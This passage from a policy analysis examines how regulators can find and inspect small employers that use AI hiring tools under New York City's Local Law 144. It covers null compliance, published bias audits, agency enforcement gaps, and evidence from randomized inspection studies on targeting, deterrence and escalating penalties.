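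The study doesn't show that about 95% of these employers were breaking the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two firms can therefore use the same software while only one needs an audit. If the manager of the 20-person firm gives the score the same weight as work experience, the firm has no duties under the law, and nobody outside the firm can tell how much weight the manager gives the score.

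An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might never have heard of the law, or might have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It might still be looking for an auditor, or it might have an audit that it chose not to publish or posted where the students couldn't find it. It might also have sent its notices by email. Wright and colleagues call this situation null compliance, meaning that outsiders can't tell whether the missing document is a violation. Outsiders can count the employers that complied but can't calculate what share of covered employers did. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One had stopped using such tools for New York jobs because of the law.

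The sample consisted of employers that had recently hired Cornell University graduates, leading internship providers, and employers the researchers already knew had posted audits. It therefore shows little about firms with 20 staff. A similar search among small firms would probably turn up fewer documents, and missing documents would be even harder to interpret.

A broader definition would leave employers less room to decide that they are exempt. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, an account of the study by one of the organisations behind it, proposes defining covered software by what it does. A tool that ranks applicants would then be covered regardless of how much the manager relied on the ranking. Illinois has moved in this direction with draft rules that require notice whenever an employer uses AI to "influence or facilitate" a covered employment decision, according to JD Supra's *Illinois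 Adopts AI-in-Employment Regulations*.

The US Chamber of Commerce objects that broad definitions could capture routine business software (Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*). It was commenting on newer AI bills in New York, but the objection applies here too. A broad test makes violations easier to prove, but it also imposes duties on more firms whose use of AI harms nobody. That tradeoff seems acceptable when the duty is as light as giving notice, but an annual independent audit is a lot to ask of a firm that barely looks at the score.

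### When publishing costs more than silence

Suppose the 20-person firm pays for an audit and learns that its tool's impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.6. If it posts the result, it complies with Local Law 144 but gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination lawsuit. If posting raises the chance of a $100,000 claim by two percentage points, its expected cost is $2,000. Ten days of unlawful use would bring $13,725 in penalties, but with a 1% chance of detection the expected penalty is about $137. A firm that considered only these costs would not post the result unless the chance of detection exceeded roughly 15%.

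Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may give employers this advice, and they have some evidence that employers withhold bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began searching. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* counted 25 companies that had posted audits, two of which later removed them. None of this proves that employers hide bad results, since a company may remove an audit because it has stopped using the tool.

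The legal risk of publishing depends on discrimination law as well as on the AI law. New York State has amended its human rights law to address practices that disadvantage a group, even unintentionally, without a good business reason. According to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, New York City does not require employers to act on the results of bias audits. An employer that posts a poor result and keeps using the tool could therefore comply with the city's rules and still face a claim under state law. Protecting employers from some lawsuits if they publish a poor result and then fix the problem would give them less reason to stay silent, but it would also weaken the legal position of applicants the tool had already rejected.

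### The 116 published audits

Gerchick and colleagues tried to find every audit that employers, vendors and auditors had published under the law by early November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central list. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit. The reports covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. That software doesn't always score people, so the missing audits are another case of null compliance.

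In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. The earlier study counted individual ratios instead of audits, and found that nine of 386 were low. Its 13 distinct reports contained about 30 ratios each, so even a small share of low ratios can still put at least one in many of the audits. The newer figure shows that many employers were willing to publish at least one low ratio.

Many of the audits would be little use to an inspector. Some used invented test data, including applicant scores from a random number generator. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was missing. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the highest and lowest selection rates that the missing people could produce. If a group has a known applicants, s of whom the tool selected, and x applicants of unknown sex or race could all belong to it, the true selection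 rate lies between

s/(a + x) and (s + x)/(a + x)

In the earlier example, the tool advanced 40 of 100 women. If 20 more applicants did not state their sex and all were women, the women's rate could be anywhere from 33% to 50%, and their impact ratio from 0.67 to 1. If missing applicants always belonged to one group, 70% of the published ratios could really be below 0.8. That extreme case is unlikely, and if they resemble the other applicants, the share falls to 28%.

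Employers also seem to have been lax about the annual deadline. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and they knew of no enforcement action under the law when they wrote. They recommend that employers submit their audits to the agency in a standard format and that the agency publish them all on one page. This would make it easy to see who had failed to renew, but not which firms had never filed.

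### What the city found when it looked

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the findings. The auditors called the city's 311 helpline with questions about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls went to the wrong place and never reached DCWP. Complaints are already rare because few applicants know they have grounds for one. If real callers were misdirected at the same rate, DCWP also missed three-quarters of the complaints people tried to make by phone.

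DCWP had also reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and identified one problem. According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits. If all 17 were real, DCWP caught about 6% of the violations in documents it already had. These companies had told the public that they used a hiring tool and had published an audit of it, so DCWP only had to recognize the violations. The Comptroller concluded that DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Written procedures and some training might improve detection considerably without any new powers.

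The agency accepted most of the recommendations. It agreed to route complaints properly, train staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. A demonstration could help an inspector decide whether a tool is in scope by showing whether it sorts applicants by score before the manager reads anything. But the firm may use the tool differently when no inspector is watching.

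Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has led DCWP since early 2026. In March, the agency could not afford even an online form for complaints under new laws on delivery and ride-share companies that cut off workers' access to their apps, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Mamdani's Regulatory War on Delivery Apps Under Threat Amid Budget Crunch* (2026). Mayor Zohran Mamdani later proposed $78.4 million for the agency, up from $74.7 million in his preliminary budget, while the City Council wanted about $110.4 million (City & State (2026)). By November, the law firm WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) warned clients that the agency had more money, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division.

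The new division's best-known result so far is helping to recover $131.5 million from DoorDash for food delivery workers, as Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division* reports. Data analysis suits a case where one large company pays a great many workers, but it is much harder to apply to thousands of small employers that each hire a few people a year and have sent the city no data. The Chief, a newspaper for city workers, reports in *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. Local Law 144 is one of these laws.

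WilmerHale also notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas, which force a company to hand over information. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier accounts that the agency could only wait for complaints, though WilmerHale is mainly describing the city's general consumer protection law. With a subpoena, the agency could ask an employer how it weighs its scores, which would settle whether the law applies. But it would still need a reason to choose that employer from all those in the city.

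### Registers

Most agencies lack a list of deployers, which a register would supply. The EU's AI Act creates a database where developers must register most high-risk systems and public bodies must register the ones they use. Private deployers have no such duty, so the 20-person firm will not be in it.

Registers depend on people filling them in. In February 2024, the UK government told its central departments they must publish records of their algorithmic tools. The Guardian reported in November that no department had registered a tool since then. Departments published a batch of records soon afterwards. If ministries with legal teams needed a newspaper story to prompt them, small firms will probably need reminders and some penalty for ignoring them.

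A regulator can register large numbers of small organisations. The UK's data protection regulator, for example, keeps a public register of more than a million organisations that pay its annual fee. But while a business generally knows that it holds customers' names and addresses, it may not know that its recruitment software includes AI, particularly if the supplier added the feature in an update.

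A register shows which firms admit to using AI, but not how they use it. It misses firms that are unaware of the duty and firms that are avoiding attention, which may be the ones most worth inspecting. It also includes cautious firms that sign up although the law doesn't cover them. An agency could improve the register by adding a yes-or-no question about hiring software to a form that every employer already files. Firms would then have to answer, and a false "no" would itself be a violation. This would remove much of the null compliance, provided the question described what the software does and left the agency to decide whether the law applies.

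### Complaints from applicants and staff

Complaints can reveal what no register or website contains, such as a rejection without an explanation. They work best when the people affected know one another. New York's delivery workers won a settlement after two worker groups persuaded 280 of them to come forward (Streetsblog NYC, *Agency Needs More Funding to Expand Delivery Worker Protections*, 2025). Complaints would probably work less well for the 149 people whom the 20-person firm rejected, because they have never met and have no organisation.

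Employees know more than applicants do, because they can see whether the manager ever opens an application with a low score. But in a firm of 20, the owner would quickly guess who had complained. Bills before the New York City Council in October 2026 would pay bounties to people who report AI violations, which might persuade some employees to risk being identified. Tomkowitz, for the Chamber, argues that bounties and private lawsuits may encourage speculative claims and raise costs without improving safety.

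An agency that relies on complaints will mostly hear about violations that people notice and resent, which are not necessarily the most harmful. Some complaints will be mistaken, since an applicant rejected within minutes may blame software when a manager read the application quickly. Every complaint also takes staff time. DCWP handled thousands of them in 2024 with a staff of 40, according to Documented's *Mamdani's Executive Budget Increases Funding for Worker Protection Agency*, and the city's human rights commission had a backlog of 762 cases (Documented's *Mamdani's Proposed Budget Threatens Cuts to Labor and Human Rights Agencies*). If better notices told applicants how to complain, the agency would need more staff to handle the additional complaints.

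### Automated checks of websites and chatbots

Software can visit far more websites than inspectors can, and European regulators and researchers have used it to check cookie banners. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined 680 popular UK websites that used one of the five leading consent pop-ups. Only 11.8% met the minimum requirements the researchers derived from EU law. In January 2025, the UK's data protection regulator reported that it had assessed the country's top 200 websites and raised concerns with 134 of them. These popular sites mostly don't belong to small firms, but scanning a small firm's site takes no more work.

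Automated scanning suits cookie violations because the whole breach happens in the visitor's browser. A scanner can click "reject" and check whether the site stores tracking cookies anyway. With hiring tools, it can detect only whether the careers page has a notice or an audit and, when the "apply" button leads to the software supplier's website, which supplier the employer uses. Identifying the supplier doesn't show whether the employer has turned on the scoring feature.

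This leads to many false alarms. Suppose a scanner finds 10,000 careers pages that link to hiring software, that 3,000 of these employers use it to score applicants in a way the law covers, and that 300 of those 3,000 post a notice. If nobody else posts one, the scanner flags 9,700 pages, of which only 2,700, or 28%, are violations. An agency that fined every flagged firm would usually be wrong, but it could sensibly send each one a question and use the answers to start a register.

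Audit summaries are easier to check once someone has found them. Software can test whether an audit is more than a year old, whether the selection rates match the numbers of applicants, and whether the date of first use is missing, as it was in 86% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined. Language models could probably do most of this cheaply, with a person reviewing the problems they flag. Inconsistent formats caused much of the researchers' trouble, so a standard format would reduce errors further.

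An agency can check chatbots in a similar way, using software that starts a conversation, asks whether a human is replying and saves the transcript. According to WilmerHale, DCWP has proposed rules on AI chatbots. A chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, so one correct answer proves little. If it wrongly claims to be human in 5% of conversations, an agency needs 59 conversations for a 95% chance of catching it.

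### Test applications

The Cornell students never applied for a job, so they could not see notices that employers sent by email. An agency could submit applications itself and record the responses. If an employer admits to using a covered tool, one application may be enough to show that it sent no notice. If the employer doesn't admit this, the agency faces null compliance again, because a rejection without a notice is legal when a person made the decision.

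Proving discrimination this way takes far more applications. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the largest US companies, or about 770 each. They randomly gave applicants distinctively Black or white names and compared how often employers contacted them. On average, Black names reduced the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, and the researchers identified 23 companies that discriminated against Black applicants. The experiment tested each company's whole hiring process, whether or not it involved software.

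No agency could test a firm with 20 staff this way. To have an 80% chance of detecting a tool that advances 50% of men and 40% of women, the agency would need to send about 390 applications from each sex. The firm in the example received 150 real applications for its vacancy, so it would notice another 780, and its manager would waste days on them. The agency would do better to test the software directly and apply what it learns to everyone who uses it.

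### Private lawsuits

A private lawsuit can uncover more than most of these methods, because US courts can order a company to hand over internal documents and make its managers testify. The agency also doesn't have to pay for the lawsuit. Local Law 144 creates no right to sue over a missing audit, but it doesn't limit applicants' other rights, including the right to bring a discrimination claim.

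Lawyers who work for a share of the winnings choose cases that pay, so they usually bring large discrimination claims against large employers, since a firm with $200,000 in assets can't pay millions. But when a violation is visible from outside the business and the law sets a fixed sum for it, a lawyer can file the same complaint against hundreds of small businesses and settle each one quickly.

California's disability access law shows how this can turn out. The state legislature found that two law firms had filed 54% of the complaints about physical barriers in buildings between 2012 and 2014, and that such suits often targeted small businesses with boilerplate complaints and apparently sought quick cash settlements instead of repairs. Lawyers have since filed thousands of suits a year in the United States over websites that people with disabilities can't use. Most of the defendants have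 annual revenue below $25 million, according to UsableNet, a company that sells accessibility services and counts these cases.

These cases show that private lawsuits can reach small firms an agency would never visit. A right to sue over missing AI notices would probably have a similar effect, since lawyers could find targets with the same kind of scanner an agency would use. They would get the same false alarms, but these would cost firms more. If defending a case costs $30,000 and settling it costs $5,000, a small firm may well settle even when the law never applied to its tool. The number of settlements would then be a poor guide to how many firms had broken the law.

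## How many inspections, and of whom

Once an agency has found some of its deployers, it must decide how many to inspect and which ones. Its past records are a poor guide because inspectors usually go where they expect trouble. If inspected workplaces have more injuries than others the next year, the inspections may have failed, or the inspectors may have picked dangerous workplaces. A lottery solves this problem because it makes the inspected and uninspected firms alike on average. Agencies in the United States, India, Norway, Chile and Kenya have chosen inspections this way, though none of them was enforcing an AI law.

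### What a safety inspection achieves

California's workplace safety agency picked some of its inspections at random within high-injury industries. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were also eligible. The comparison covered only single-site firms with at least ten employees. After an inspection, injuries fell by about 9% and the cost of injuries by 26%. The researchers found no effect on employment, sales, credit ratings or the firm's survival.

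A US Department of Labor review with the same title as the study rates this causal evidence as moderate. The researchers knew which firms the lottery had picked but not the full list it had drawn from, so they had to build their own comparison group.

A programme run by OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, allows a stronger test. Each year OSHA surveyed workplaces in hazardous industries and put the roughly 3,500 with the highest injury rates on a primary list and the next 7,000 on a secondary one. When a local office could not inspect every workplace on a list, software chose among them at random. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, used the lists from 2001 to 2010 and found that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%. More than half of the workplaces were in manufacturing.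 The survey covered only those with at least 40 employees until 2009 and at least 20 after that, so the 20-person firm would have qualified only under the later threshold.

The study's funder reads the evidence more cautiously. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* estimates that each inspection led to 0.8 fewer serious injuries over four years, a 4% reduction. The result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). OSHA later inspected 24% of the workplaces that the lottery had passed over, which probably made the comparison group safer too. This estimate is lower partly because it doesn't correct for those inspections.

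An inspection looks like good value on either figure. It cost OSHA about $3,400, and Johnson and colleagues estimate that a serious injury costs society about $54,000, so preventing 0.8 injuries is worth about $43,000. This comparison leaves out what employers spent fixing hazards.

### Doubling inspections in Gujarat

In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) tested whether doubling the number of inspections does twice as much good, working with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India. They randomly assigned 481 of 960 highly polluting plants to receive extra inspections for about two years. The government classified all the plants as small or medium, meaning that they had less than about $2 million of capital investment.

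In the 2014 working paper by Duflo and colleagues, plants in the comparison group received 1.4 inspections a year and those in the treatment group received 3.24. The regulator found more violations in the treatment group and sent more citations. But when independent teams measured pollution at the end, 61% of readings in the comparison group were within the legal limits, and the treatment group's share was only 3.6 percentage points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Average pollution did not fall significantly.

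The extra visits turned up almost no additional extreme polluters, the plants that mattered most. The regulator reserved its costly penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mainly for plants with pollution readings at least five times a limit. In the first year it found 35 such plants in the treatment group, which received more than twice as many visits, and 33 in the comparison group. The regulator apparently already knew about most of them. It was visiting some plants up to ten times a year and about half of the plants less than once.

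Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections the regulator chose itself reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have. The estimate comes from simulations using a model fitted to the experiment, so it is less certain than the experimental results. The regulator still had poor information, and better monitoring would have reduced pollution further.

The return on extra visits was probably also low because a plant at twice the legal limit could expect little more than a citation, which gave it only a weak reason to spend money on equipment. Most of the improvement came from plants close to the limit, which could comply cheaply. An AI agency that doubled its inspections but never penalised ordinary violations might get a similar result, with more firms posting notices but few paying for proper human review.

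### First inspections under a new rule

A Norwegian experiment with importers is closer to the situation of small deployers, because importers also sell or use things that somebody else designed and may not know what is inside them. In 2007, Norway's environmental agency began to enforce rules on hazardous substances in imported goods such as toys and electronics, which it had mostly ignored until then. Telle (2012), in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*, reports that the agency got a list of about 2,000 importers from customs records. It knew little about how well they complied, so it chose whom to audit at random within groups defined by type of business, size and potential harm.

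The agency carried out 534 audits in three years. An official visited the firm in 114 of them, and the firm filled in the same form itself in the other 420. Officials found violations at 54% of the firms they visited, while the self-audits revealed violations at only 30%. Because the type of audit was random, both groups of firms should have been breaking the rules equally often, so the self-audits missed many violations.

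Audits led to a large reduction in violations at the audited firms. The agency found violations at 41% of firms it had not audited the year before and at 26% of those it had. The violation rate was 28 percentage points lower after a visit and 12 points lower after a self-audit. A letter announcing more frequent audits had no detectable effect.

A second audit seems to add less than the first. Firms audited in both of the previous two years had a violation rate 23 points lower than firms audited in neither, compared with the 15-point difference after an audit in the previous year. On these figures, auditing two firms once each would reduce violations more than auditing one firm twice. However, the study recorded only whether a firm had any violation, not how serious it was. The firms were also not tiny, as those the agency did not reach in a given year had 56 employees on average.

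*Randomized Regulation* (Bedoya, Das and Dolinger, 2023) describes a trial in Kenya in which inspectors visited every health facility in selected local markets. Before the reform, they had reached about 4% of facilities a year. The trial divided 1,348 facilities in three counties into 273 markets and assigned about two-thirds of the markets to the new inspection system. Many facilities were very small, and the private ones saw an average of 11 patients a day. Inspectors used a 471-item checklist, which the facilities received in advance. Low scorers got a deadline for improvement, and the worst or unlicensed facilities faced closure.

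Safety scores rose by 0.49 standard deviations. For licensed private and non-profit facilities, the increase was about 9 points on a 100-point scale, or 23%. The inspections cost roughly $300 per facility. The scores measured equipment and procedures, and the study had no data on whether fewer patients became ill. It also can't separate the effect of the visits from that of the checklist and the threat of closure, because all three were introduced together.

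The plants in Gujarat already knew the rules and had dealt with the regulator for years, whereas most of the Norwegian importers and Kenyan clinics were receiving their first serious check. This may explain much of the difference in results. On a first visit, an inspector can explain what the law requires as well as check whether the firm has broken it. Most small deployers in 2027 will also be new to inspection, so even inspecting them at random could do considerable good. The Gujarat result will become more relevant once an agency has visited the same firms several times.

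### Two rules for choosing

OSHA chose workplaces to inspect by their injury rates from two years earlier. This method is simple, but a workplace can have one unlucky year, or fix its problems before the inspector comes. Johnson and colleagues tested two alternatives that use machine learning to predict what will happen next.

Under the first rule, inspectors go where the model predicts the most serious injuries without an inspection. The model is trained on workplaces the lottery did not select, to predict later injuries from past injuries, industry, location, size, inspection history and similar facts.

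Under the second rule, inspectors go where a visit should prevent the most injuries. The number of injuries prevented is harder to predict because nobody can observe the same workplace both with and without an inspection. The researchers used a causal forest, which repeatedly sorts workplaces into groups with similar characteristics. Within each group, it compares workplaces the lottery selected with those it did not, and the difference estimates the effect of an inspection on that kind of workplace.

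With the same number of inspections, the second rule could have prevented up to twice as many injuries as OSHA's actual choices, and the first rule nearly as many as the second. The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), by the same three researchers, puts the gain at up to 16,000 fewer injured workers over the decade. The gains were similar when the researchers trained the models on earlier lists and tested them on later ones, as OSHA would have had to do.

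The results are probably similar because a workplace with many injuries also has many to prevent. If an inspection prevents 9% of injuries everywhere, it prevents 1.8 at a workplace that expects 20 and only 0.18 at one that expects two, so both rules rank the two workplaces in the same order. The first rule also has better data. Its predictions explained about 70% of the variation in injuries between workplaces, and the researchers could check them against later injuries. Estimates of an inspection's effect are noisier, which reduces the second rule's theoretical advantage.

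The two rules can pick different firms when firms respond very differently to inspection. Suppose a large employer's hiring tool wrongly rejects 100 people a year, but an inspection would prevent only five of those rejections because the employer's lawyers would contest every finding. A smaller employer wrongly rejects 40, but only because nobody told the manager to read low-scoring applications, and an inspection would prevent 30 of those rejections. The inspector would visit the large employer under the first rule and the small one under the second.

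A new AI agency would have to start with something like the first rule, because the second needs results from past inspections. It could add the second later if it had chosen some of its early inspections at random.

### What an AI agency could target on

OSHA required employers to log every work-related injury, and Gujarat's regulator could measure chimney emissions, but no employer keeps a log of applicants whom its software wrongly rejected. An AI agency would therefore have to estimate the harm from the number of people affected, the seriousness of the decision and the chance of an error by the tool or its user.

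The type of decision is a sensible place to start, because the law already singles out decisions on jobs, loans and homes. A deployer's size gives some indication of how many people its decisions affect, but the agency should count decisions instead of employees where it can. The 20-person firm scores 150 applicants for a vacancy, while a small online lender with fewer staff might score 10,000 borrowers a year.

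Sector is an easy basis for choosing whom to inspect because business registers usually record it, but it is a crude one. Recruitment agencies are more likely than bakeries to score job applicants. However, the register's sector code doesn't distinguish an agency that reads every application from one that reads none.

The tool a firm uses may be more informative. If a product's default settings send no notice to applicants, many of its customers will be breaking the law in the same way, so a violation at one is a reason to check the others. Regulators already use this logic when a violation at one factory leads them to inspect others with the same owner.

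Suppose an agency can carry out 500 inspections a year, and the firms it oversees use 40 hiring tools in equal numbers. Among firms using ten of the tools, 60% break the rules, compared with 10% among firms using the other 30, but the agency doesn't know which tools are which. Inspecting 500 firms at random would uncover about 110 violations. The agency could instead inspect five firms for each tool, which takes 200 inspections, and use the remaining 300 on firms whose tools had at least two violations in the first round. This would uncover about 190 violations, even after allowing for tools misjudged because so few firms were inspected. Real differences between tools may be smaller, which would reduce the gain.

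Complaints can identify a particular firm to inspect, but New York City's experience suggests that an agency may receive hardly any about hiring tools. They are probably better as a reason to visit one firm than as the basis of an inspection plan. Incident reports are also incomplete. The EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but a firm can report only those it notices, so one that monitors its tool carefully may file more reports than one that never checks.

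The agency also has to decide what its model should predict. Missing notices are easy to find and record, so a model trained on past violations may become very good at finding missing notices. If the agency cares more about people who lost a job or a loan unfairly, its inspectors need to record how many people each violation affected and how badly.

### Why some inspections should stay random

An agency that visits only the firms its model flags never learns about the others. Suppose inspectors visit 90 restaurants and ten estate agents, and 30% of the firms in each sector break the rules. They find 27 violations in restaurants and three in estate agents. A model based on the number of violations would rate restaurants as nine times worse, and the agency would send even more inspectors there the next year. Comparing rates solves this problem, but a sector that nobody visits has no rate to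 compare.

A modest number of random visits is enough for a useful check. Suppose an agency knows of 10,000 deployers, its model flags 1,000 of them, and it inspects 100 of the remaining 9,000 at random. If 20 of the 100 are breaking the rules, the true rate among unflagged firms is probably between 12% and 28%, or roughly 1,100 to 2,500 firms. If the rate among flagged firms is no higher, the model finds violators no better than chance.

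Lotteries also let an agency measure whether inspections work. Johnson and colleagues could measure the effect of OSHA's visits only because the agency's software had picked workplaces at random. OSHA gave up very little by doing this, since its offices could not have visited every workplace on their lists anyway. An AI agency could do the same by ranking firms by risk, listing the riskiest and drawing from that list by lottery. The firms it did not draw would serve as the comparison group.

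The other argument for random visits is deterrence. If the agency makes all 500 of its inspections at the 1,000 flagged firms, each flagged firm has a 50% chance of a visit and the other 9,000 firms have none. Moving 100 inspections to the unflagged firms gives each of them a chance of about 1.1%. That may be enough to get firms to comply with cheap duties, such as notices, but not expensive ones.

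The evidence for this deterrent effect is weak. The Norwegian letter changed nothing, and Johnson and colleagues found no effect when they compared workplaces just above and just below OSHA's cutoffs. Those above were about 30 percentage points more likely to be inspected, but among workplaces that escaped inspection, they had no fewer injuries afterwards than those below. They may not have known that an inspection was more likely, because OSHA didn't tell workplaces they were on a list until an inspector arrived. Random inspections therefore seem easier to justify by what the agency learns from them than by deterrence.

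The evidence for unpredictable timing is better, and it comes from very small businesses. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) studied market vendors in Chile during a month-long ban on selling hake, an overfished species. The fisheries agency randomly varied its inspections across 106 groups of vendors, and researchers posing as shoppers tried to buy the fish. Vendors caught selling hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

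Inspections on a fixed schedule became less effective over time, because vendors learned when the inspectors came and sold hake on other days. Visiting several times a week also worked less well than visiting once a week, because more visits gave vendors more chances to learn what inspectors overlooked. Many hid the hake and sold it to customers who asked. These results don't show that fewer inspections are always better, since the experiment lasted only a month and the researchers' model predicts that frequent visits do better in the long run.

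A company that uses an AI hiring tool can learn what inspectors ask for. If they always request the same three documents, consultants will soon sell templates for them. An agency could vary its questions and sometimes ask to see recent decisions chosen at random from the company's logs.

### Gaming the model

A targeting model changes what firms have reason to tell the agency. If reporting an incident raises the chance of an inspection, a firm may stop reporting. It may also describe its scoring tool as "administrative support" on a register, or switch to an obscure product because the agency watches the popular ones.

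Johnson and colleagues found no sign that workplaces had gamed OSHA's lists by reporting injury rates just below the cutoffs. The cutoffs usually changed from year to year, and the rates were two years old by the time OSHA used them, so a manager could hardly have known what number to aim for. OSHA also audited a random sample of the reports and imposed large fines for inaccurate ones. An AI agency could adopt all of these protections, but it would find false reports harder to prove, because a wrongly rejected applicant usually has no equivalent of an injured worker's medical records.

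The regulator could also treat an absence of reported problems as a warning sign. A lender that makes 10,000 automated decisions a year and has never recorded a problem may deserve an inspection more than a similar lender that reported two problems and fixed them.

Keeping the whole model secret would make it harder to game, but firms could not challenge its mistakes. The three OSHA researchers acknowledge that "black box" predictions raise concerns about transparency and fairness. A reasonable compromise is to publish the factors the model uses, keep the exact cutoffs private and tell each firm why it was chosen. OSHA's inspectors did something similar when they explained on arrival that the workplace had a relatively high injury rate.

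### Fairness to small firms

Rates can mislead when a firm is small. In 2008, five injuries causing days away from work per 100 full-time workers were enough to put a workplace on OSHA's secondary list. A workplace with 140 staff would have needed seven such injuries to reach the list, but a workplace with 14 would have needed only one. OSHA avoided the worst of this problem because its survey left out workplaces that small.

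An AI agency that ranked employers by complaints per applicant would face the same difficulty. One complaint from 150 applicants is a rate of 6.7 per 1,000, and an employer with 100,000 applicants would need 667 complaints to match it. The usual remedy is to pull each firm's rate towards the average, most strongly for firms with little data. If the average is one complaint per 1,000 applicants, the agency could add 1,000 imaginary applicants and one imaginary complaint to every firm's record. The small firm's rate becomes

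(1 + 1) / (150 + 1,000) = 1.7 per 1,000

while the large employer's hardly changes, at 6.6. The agency would then visit the large employer first, which seems right given how much stronger the evidence against it is.

Ranking firms by total harm sends nearly every inspector to large firms. Small employers would rarely be inspected, even if they broke the rules far more often. An agency can avoid this by setting aside some inspections for each size of firm and ranking firms only against others of similar size.

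Some predictors are questionable even if they work. The OSHA models included the firm's age and a credit score. An AI agency that used these might mostly inspect new businesses that are short of cash, including many that comply. Inspections also burden these firms more, because the manager who spends a day with the inspector is the same one who interviews applicants and pays the bills. In Norway, the firm also has to pay the agency's audit costs. If an AI agency did the same, a compliant small deployer could have to pay for an audit because the model wrongly flagged it.

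## Escalation from warning to penalty

An inspector who finds that the 20-person firm sends no notices can fine it at once, or warn it and keep the fine for a second violation. Economists and sociologists both defend warning first. Economists argue that an agency with small fines and few inspectors gets more compliance by concentrating both on firms it has already caught. Sociologists argue that owners cooperate more readily with an agency that tries persuasion before punishment.

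### Watching the firms already caught

In 1988, the economist Winston Harrington tried to explain why many firms complied with environmental rules even though inspections were rare and fines were small. If owners had only weighed the cost of complying against that year's expected penalty, most would have broken the rules. Harrington suggested that they complied because getting caught changes how the agency treats a firm afterwards.

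The model described in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) divides firms into two groups. In each period, the agency inspects a firm in group 1 with probability p₁ and fines it F₁ if it is violating. Group 2, the watched group, has a higher inspection probability p₂ and a larger fine F₂. A violator caught in group 1 moves to group 2. A firm leaves group 2 only if an inspector finds it complying, and then only with probability u. Complying costs c per period in either group.

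C₁ and C₂ are the total costs a firm expects from the next period onwards if it starts that period in group 1 or group 2. The discount factor δ is the weight the owner gives to a cost one period away, so at δ = 0.9 a $100 cost next period counts as $90 now.

A watched firm that complies pays c now and has a chance p₂u of starting the next period in group 1. A watched firm that violates risks the fine and stays in group 2 whether or not an inspector comes. The two choices cost

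comply: c + δ[p₂uC₁ + (1 − p₂u)C₂]

violate: p₂F₂ + δC₂

Complying is at least as cheap when the first line is no larger than the second. The term δC₂ appears in both and cancels, which leaves

c ≤ p₂F₂ + δp₂u(C₂ − C₁)

The first term on the right is the ordinary expected penalty. The second is the value of the chance to leave the watched group, which may lead a firm to comply even when complying costs more than the expected penalty.

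Suppose an agency inspects 1% of ordinary firms a year and only warns the violators, so p₁ = 0.01 and F₁ = 0. It inspects half of the watched firms each year, fines violators $6,000 and always releases a firm after a clean inspection (u = 1). The 20-person firm's compliance cost is $10,000, and δ is 0.9. If the firm violates in group 1 and complies in group 2, its expected costs are

C₁ = p₁F₁ + δ[p₁C₂ + (1 − p₁)C₁]

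C₂ = c + δ[p₂uC₁ + (1 − p₂u)C₂]

Solving the two equations gives about $1,600 for C₁ and $19,500 for C₂. The right side of the condition is 0.5 × $6,000 + 0.9 × 0.5 × $17,900, or about $11,050. This is more than $10,000, so the firm complies while the agency is watching it. Any fine above about $3,900 would be enough. An owner who thought only about the current year would comply only if the fine were more than $20,000.

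But the firm breaks the rules for as long as it stays in group 1. Beyond the first fine, the worst that can happen if the agency catches it is that it has to start paying for compliance, which it would already be doing if it complied now. The watched group therefore adds no deterrence to the first fine, and a firm in group 1 complies only if c is at most p₁F₁. In the example, the firm spends an average of 100 years in group 1 for every two in group 2, so only about 2% of such firms are complying at any time.

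Keeping firms in the watched group longer raises the share that comply. If the agency releases only one firm in four after a clean inspection, about 7% comply at any given time. The fine then has to be at least $9,800, because firms wait longer for the reward for complying.

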